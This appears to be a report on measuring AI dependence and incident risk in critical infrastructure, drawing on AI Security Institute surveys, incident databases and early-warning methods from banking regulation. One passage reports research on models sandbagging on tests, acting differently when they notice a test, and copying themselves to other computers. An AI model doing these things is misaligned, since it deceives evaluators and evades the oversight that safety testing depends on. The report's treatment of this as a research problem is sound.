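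Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size, but size can't explain most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's survey responses by employment and got 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The rest probably comes from differences in question wording, which firms were surveyed and who answered. The 78% came from senior executives, who may feel pressure to say they use AI, while 10 to 11% of the Census Bureau's respondents didn't know whether their firm used it. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending data and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026.

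Even a perfect count of AI users would be a poor measure of dependence. A dental practice that drafts reminder letters with AI and a hospital that can't dispense drugs without it each count as one user. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Business surveys may also miss town-owned water systems.

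Adding one question would make such surveys much more useful for infrastructure: "If your AI tools stopped working today, how long could you keep providing your main service?" Many answers would be guesses, but they would show regulators where to hold drills first.

### The AI Security Institute's search for real use

The UK's AI Security Institute set up a societal resilience team to find out how people use advanced AI outside the laboratory. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists this work as a new activity for 2025 and acknowledges that it is unclear how critical sectors are deploying AI. The institute planned to combine large datasets with interviews, case studies and visits.

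The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets four priorities: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. Critical overreliance means depending too much on AI for decisions such as how to run energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks. The institute wants to map which sectors and groups use AI for which tasks, including unapproved uses, and then build indicators of the resulting risks.

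The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects on these problems, chosen from more than 300 applications. One project, led by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner company, covers AI in high-hazard industries. Others cover AI agents in telecoms networks, the oversight of language models in clinics, and how to investigate and learn from AI incidents.

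#### What the institute has measured so far

In a survey of 2,028 British people in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year and 4% did so daily. The institute also monitored an online forum for users of AI companions. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. Operators could measure dependence on AI at work similarly, for instance by counting calls to a hospital's IT desk while an AI service is down.

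The report's discussion of critical infrastructure has figures only for finance. The institute classified more than 1,000 public servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to outside tools, by how much they let an agent do by itself. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extended this work to 177,436 tools for AI agents. Tools for taking action, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments grew 34-fold in just over a year, from 47 to 1,578. But the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payments may not have become a larger part of what agents do.

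Public tools can give early warning of abilities that AI companies later add to their own products. Someone published an unofficial tool for using Google Calendar in December 2024, and Anthropic added the same ability to its products four months after that, and OpenAI eight months after. Monitoring public tools is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of agents making payments.

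Stein's data are much less informative about power stations and hospitals. Tools for public safety, industry, logistics, health care and a few other fields make up about 5% of the collection and less than 1% of downloads. Infrastructure operators may have few such tools, or may build private ones that the monitor doesn't cover. Downloads also don't show whether anyone used a tool. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start making their own tools as they need them.

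Unapproved AI use is particularly hard to count from outside an organisation because staff have a reason to hide it, but an operator can check its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that AI agents leave settings files in a user's folders, which reveal an installed agent even when it isn't running. A control room could report how many of these agents were unapproved. The check wouldn't catch an engineer who uses a personal phone to ask a chatbot for advice.

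### Why incident counts rise

Most public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reviewed the main ones as they stood in September 2024. The AI Incident Database had 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports about them. The AIAAIC Repository had 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor aimed to track incidents in real time but, unlike the other two, didn't accept submissions from the public.

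The number in any such database depends on more than the amount of harm:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that someone records

Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents in a year, people notice 40% of them, and 10% of those are entered in a database, so it gains 40 incidents. The next year, better safeguards reduce the true number to 800, but staff training raises the share that people notice to 50%, and press interest and a new legal duty raise the share of those that are recorded to 30%. The database now gains 120 incidents, three times as many as the year before, even though AI caused a fifth fewer.

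Growth in AI use raises the incident count, even if each use becomes safer. Few organisations publish the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. The number of severe incidents can be more informative than the total, because reporters and regulators are less likely to miss a death than a minor error.

Incident reports also depend on how the law defines an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this excludes most blackouts, because the power comes back. A regulator who counted only these reports could miss years of repeated service interruptions caused by AI if each lasted a few hours, unless they also caused deaths or other harms that the law covers.

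#### A standard record for telecoms and energy

The databases are hard to combine because they record different things. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database had no field for the sector affected, while AIAAIC had none for the affected parties. Neither recorded an incident's severity, its cause or the version of the AI software.

They propose a standard record with 30 fields, four of which hold details about the submitter and would stay private. For telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure, they add categories for the type of incident, the system affected, the severity, the cause and the harm. A grid company could record that a faulty AI setting (cause) at a control centre (system) led to a regional outage (moderate severity). Telecoms companies could use the same categories, so an analyst could check whether both sectors had trouble with the same product.

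The record still lacks some fields that infrastructure analysts would need, including how long the service was down, how many customers lost it and whether the backup worked. It names the application and its developer but has no separate field for the underlying model or cloud provider, so two failures caused by the same model or provider could look unrelated. The severity levels are also vague. "Regional outages" are moderate and "major nationwide outages" are critical, but a region could be anything from a few villages to half a country.

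Agarwal and Nene want databases to exclude events that no AI application caused. They object, for example, that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. Their rule keeps a database focused, but it would exclude the sudden disconnections of data centres in Virginia, which are among the best-measured disturbances to infrastructure from AI's growth. A separate label for harms from AI's physical facilities would keep such events without confusing them with software failures.

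### From a test score to a power station

Model capability is the first of the four indicators to change, because testers can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries, puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. That range is wider than the AI Security Institute's 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks, but it still gives operators a rough deadline for preparing.

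But a model's score doesn't measure how well a power station can withstand an attack. Suppose a new model raises the chance that an attempted break-in reaches a power company's office network from 10% to 50%, and that two stations each face ten attempts a year. At station A, half of the successful break-ins stop generation. At station B, only one in 100 does, because the controls are on a separate network and staff can run the plant by hand.

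| | Expected stoppages a year before | Expected stoppages a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Station A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Station B | 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |

The risk grows fivefold at both stations, but station A's risk is 50 times station B's both before and after. A test can help estimate the growth, but only someone who knows the stations can estimate the difference between them. The growth estimate would be wrong if the new model also led more people to attempt attacks, or if the test was easier than attacking a real network, as in the institute's simulations without defenders.

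The AI Security Institute similarly warns that its tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers are simplified, and that success in them doesn't guarantee success in real conditions. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 such tests, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

Scores can also be too low if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging, although some models behaved differently when they noticed a test. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann considered such behaviour, and other ways models undermine control, a major practical challenge for safety testing.

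Greater capability may even raise the risk of accidents. A more capable assistant gives a control room fewer wrong answers, but staff may then check it less and use it for more important decisions. If its error rate halves while staff act on three times as many of its answers without checking, the number of unchecked mistakes they act on rises by half. Capability scores therefore need to be read alongside measures of use.

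### What the Singapore Consensus wants to monitor

The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience its fourth area of research in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. This area covers "ecosystem monitoring", which means tracking AI systems, their output and their effects across society. The last column of the table lists ways each kind of monitoring could help infrastructure authorities.

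| What to monitor | What researchers would develop | Possible use for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| AI that developers use internally | Measures of how far AI automates AI research; secure ways for outside authorities to learn about high-risk internal systems | Warning of new abilities before release |
| Cloud services and chips | Ways to see who uses computing power, where and for what | Finding data centres on which many services depend |
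| Users | Ways to spot people who misuse a model or whom it may harm | Early signs of interest in attacking utilities |
| Patterns of use | Private ways to collect and share data on use and its effects | Showing which sectors rely on which models |
| AI-generated content | Detectors, watermarks and labels | Checking false reports of a bank failure or blackout |
| Origins of models | Ways to identify a model and what it derives from | Finding operators that run copies of the same flawed model |

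Tracing the origins of models could reveal shared flaws that a list of suppliers or a survey of AI use would miss. For example, a hospital and a power company might each run a modified copy of the same open-weight model under different names.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that determined people can get around most of these methods and that few organisations have fully implemented them. For example, altering content can remove its watermark, and a malicious user can spread suspicious requests over several accounts. Better monitoring of users also threatens their privacy, so the Consensus calls for ways to learn from usage data without exposing individuals.

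The Consensus also calls for companies and countries to share incident reports, as rival aircraft manufacturers share accident data. But aircraft accidents are usually obvious, unlike the cases that a sepsis model misses. The Consensus is a research agenda rather than a policy document, so it doesn't require any agency or company to collect this information.

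## How can a monitoring body tell a warning from a false alarm?

A monitoring body usually can't tell whether a single alarm is false. But it can estimate how often alarms of that kind are right, and agree beforehand on a response worth making at those odds. Economists have tested warnings of currency and banking crises this way for almost 30 years, and even their best indicators miss some crises and raise false alarms. Warnings of AI hazards are harder to test because there are very few past failures to compare them with.

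### A baseline, a threshold and an action

To turn an indicator into a warning, someone has to choose a baseline (its normal value), a threshold (how far from the baseline counts as alarming) and an action to take when the indicator crosses the threshold. Agreeing on the action in advance helps because, once an alarm sounds, whoever has to pay for the response has a reason to call the alarm false.

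Bank regulation offers a well-developed example of how to set warning thresholds. International rules introduced after the 2008 crisis let regulators require banks to hold an extra buffer of capital, which banks build up in good times and use to absorb losses in bad ones. Regulators' main guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares a country's ratio of private debt to economic output with a baseline, the ratio's long-run trend. Under the rule described in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014), banks need no buffer while the gap is below 2 percentage points, and the requirement reaches its maximum of 2.5% when the gap passes 10 points. Regulators may depart from the rule, but they are expected to explain their decisions with reference to it.

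AI developers have begun to set thresholds too. After 16 developers signed commitments at a summit in Seoul, companies published frameworks naming the capabilities that would oblige them to act, for example by pausing deployment (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 25% for defining its thresholds and called its indicator "overly vague". One threshold in that framework is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This sets a baseline but no number for the acceleration, so two people could look at the same data and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

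### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a crisis begins in 1% of quarters. An indicator sounds in 80% of those quarters, but also in 5% of the quiet ones. Over 1,000 quarters, the expected results are:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |

The chance that an alarm is right is 8 ÷ 57.5, or about 14%. Most alarms are false because quarters without a crisis outnumber quarters with one by 99 to 1. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of a crisis from 1% to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%.

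A higher threshold would make alarms more reliable but miss more crises. If the indicator raised an alarm in 1% of quiet quarters and 50% of crisis quarters, about a third of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss half the crises.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Acting on an alarm makes sense if:

cost of acting < chance of a crisis × loss from a crisis × share of the loss that acting prevents

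Suppose losing an AI supplier would cost a region's hospitals $100 million. Putting extra staff on call and printing patient summaries for three months would cost $1 million and prevent 20% of the loss. If an alarm has a 14% chance of being real, the expected saving from acting on it is 0.14 × $100 million × 0.2, or $2.8 million. The hospitals should act, even though the money will be wasted about six times in seven.

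Replacing the AI service for the quarter might cost $10 million and prevent half the loss. The expected saving is then $7 million, so this alarm alone doesn't justify the replacement. The hospitals would need evidence that raised the chance of a crisis above 20%.

If the first precaution cost only $20,000, it wouldn't need a warning system. It would be worth taking even when the indicator gave no warning, because the expected saving would still be about $40,000.

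When a monitoring body weighs the downsides of acting on a warning, it should also count the risk that false alarms will lead staff to ignore warnings, as with the sepsis alerts.

### What currency crises taught economists

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching several economic indicators and treating an extreme value of any of them as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. They judged each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

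noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal

The threshold chosen for each indicator was the one with the lowest ratio. It was set as a percentile of each country's own history, so the same fall in exports could be alarming in one country and ordinary in another.

The ratio shows how much an alarm should change anyone's mind:

odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds before it ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

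The invented indicator above has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 0.0625. Dividing the original odds of 1 to 99 by 0.0625 gives odds of about 0.16 to 1, or the same 14% chance as before.

Real indicators are much noisier. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, recalculated the ratios for 23 countries. The best indicator, the distance of a country's inflation-adjusted exchange rate from its trend, had a ratio of 0.25. If crises occurred in 1% of quarters, only 4% of its alarms would be correct. Growth in bank deposits had a ratio of 1.63, so it signalled more often in quiet months than before crises.

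Berg and Pattillo then tested how well the method would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis using only earlier data. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis and counted anything above 25% as an alarm. Of 83 alarms, 52 were false, and the method caught only 31 of 122 pre-crisis observations. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the observations without an alarm, so the method was slightly better than guessing, and it did better than two rival models.

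Thailand, where the crisis began, had an estimated risk below 17% throughout 1996. Brazil and the Philippines, which did not count as crisis countries at the time, were above 30%. There is less evidence for even the modest overall success than there appears to be, because the observations are monthly and a single crisis can account for many of them.

The best indicator also depends on the purpose. Edison (2000) extended the method to 28 countries in a Federal Reserve study, *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* The exchange-rate measure ranked first for low noise but 15th for the share of crises in which it gave any signal. Edison concluded that such a system was a useful diagnostic tool but no substitute for studying each country. Frankel and Saravelos (2010) nevertheless found, in a review of more than 80 papers, that central bank reserves and the exchange-rate measure had been the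 most useful indicators.

### The record of the credit gap

The credit-to-GDP gap has a better record. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared it with five other indicators in 26 countries and found it the best single predictor of banking crises two to five years ahead. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, set an alarm threshold of 9 percentage points, which gave the fewest false alarms per correct one while catching at least two-thirds of crises. A lower "amber" threshold caught at least 90% but gave more false alarms.

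In the same study, the chance of a crisis within three years of an indicator crossing its threshold is roughly 50%. This is different from the share of crises caught, which is two-thirds. Requiring a property boom as well as a credit boom produced fewer false alarms.

The study had data on the credit gap from 42 jurisdictions, in many cases going back to 1980, but these included only 30 crises, so thresholds based on them are fragile. In Britain, a threshold of 9 would have caught the crises of 1991 and 2007, but a threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis.

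A long boom also pulls up the trend against which the credit-to-GDP gap is measured, so the gap can close while the danger remains. In the Netherlands, the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and concluded that the trend should adjust much faster than the standard method allows. However, *Credit gap as real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (2025), a South African central bank briefing, found that the gap predicted 75% of turning points in the country's financial cycle.

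Miettinen and Nier (2025), in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, report that about 85 jurisdictions had rules for a bank capital buffer, but only 17 had one in place when COVID-19 arrived. Most had been waiting for a credit boom, but the pandemic shock had nothing to do with credit. Miettinen and Nier recommend building a buffer in ordinary times, when banks are profitable and can build it gradually at low cost. ECB and ESRB (2025) count 17 European countries that now take this approach, partly because regulators find it hard to identify risks in time.

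Infrastructure operators could apply the same reasoning to AI. For a hospital, keeping paper forms in every ward and teaching new staff to use them is probably cheap enough to do without waiting for an indicator to change.

### Why AI hazards resist this kind of testing

Thirty banking crises were barely enough to set one threshold, and nobody has a comparable list of AI failures that disrupted several sectors. With only one or two events, an analyst who tries enough indicators will find one that appears to predict them. If each of 20 independent, useless indicators has a 10% chance of giving a signal before an event by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Berg and Pattillo raised a similar concern about currency crises, for which they had far more data.

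AI also changes faster than the relationships that economists study. A warning threshold for lending can be based on decades of data, although new regulation may make it less reliable. A hospital may spend a year measuring the normal error rate of its AI assistant, then need a new baseline because the supplier has replaced the underlying model twice in that time.

Operators may also change their behaviour once someone starts measuring it. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a variable can lose its value as a guide once policy depends on it. For example, a power company judged on its average time to fix software flaws could improve that average without making the grid safer, by fixing the easy flaws first and leaving the dangerous ones open.

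A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If an alarm leads hospitals to prepare and they get through an outage without harm, a simple count would record an alarm with no crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis point out that when an indicator's predictive record weakens for this reason, it is a sign of success. The monitoring body should therefore record how people responded to each alarm as well as what happened next.

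### What can stand in for a historical record

A monitoring body can use near misses to confirm the early steps of a predicted failure, but not to determine how often a near miss would become a disaster. The most reliable counts of near misses come from automatic instruments, such as those that record small grid disturbances, because they don't depend on someone deciding to file a report.

Deliberate outage drills test whether people can work without the AI, but not how likely they are to lose it. Even if a hospital passes ten drills out of ten, its true chance of failing one could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Staff may also perform better when they know a drill is coming. And no authority could safely switch off the same service in every hospital at once, so drills can't test an outage that hits them all together.

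Stress tests can cover that case because they calculate the effects of an imagined shock. Miettinen and Nier call them a natural way to decide how large a bank's buffer should be. A test could estimate how many patients would wait if 40 hospitals lost their records service for two days, or how traders' AI agents might react to bad news, as in the Bank of England's simulations. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so analysts should compare them with results from drills and small outages. Even an accurate model doesn't show how likely the shock is.

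Experts can estimate how likely an event is, and a monitoring body can check some of their forecasts within months. For example, it could ask them each quarter whether a particular AI provider will have an outage of more than four hours. If an expert answers 100 such questions with a 10% chance and about ten of the outages happen, the expert is well calibrated for that kind of event. That record is weak evidence that the same expert can accurately estimate the chance of a once-in-a-century collapse. Averaging several experts' estimates doesn't correct their errors if they have all read the same papers and share the same blind spot.

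An authority could use forecasts to estimate how often a provider will fail, drills to learn how long each hospital can cope, and a stress test to estimate the harm if all the hospitals fail together. This would check parts of the calculation, but only a real crisis could test all of it.

### A specification for one indicator

This hypothetical specification covers a hospital's ability to manage without AI. The numbers are illustrative.

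| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Measure | Hours an emergency department can work safely with its AI services off. The clock stops when more than 5% of urgent patients wait longer than the hospital's limit |
| Source | Timed drills with simulated patients, at the numbers of a busy shift, with an observer from another hospital |
| Frequency | Every six months, and within 30 days of a major change to an AI service |
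| Baseline | Average of the department's first two drills |
| Threshold | Below 8 hours, the length of the supplier's longest outage in the past three years, or more than a quarter below the baseline |
| Owner | Head of emergency planning at the regional health authority |
| Action after one failed drill | Put extra staff on call, print patient summaries every shift, and repeat the drill within 30 days with different staff |
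| Action after two in a row | Allow no new uses of AI in the department until it passes |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or after the first real outage of more than two hours, if that comes sooner |

The second drill limits false alarms. Suppose one department in ten is unprepared, and 80% of those departments fail a drill, but so do 10% of the prepared ones. After one failed drill, the chance that a department is unprepared is 47%. After two in a row it is 88%, but only 64% of unprepared departments fail both. So it makes sense to start the cheap measures after the first failure and save the expensive one for the second. The two-drill figures assume that the results are independent, which is why the repeat drill needs different staff.

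At the review, the authority should compare the drills with any real outages. If a department lasted ten hours in its drill but struggled after three in an outage, the drill is probably measuring the wrong thing, and changing the threshold won't fix that. If every department has passed, the authority should run a few unannounced drills to find out whether the hospitals are well prepared or have only learned to pass the drills.
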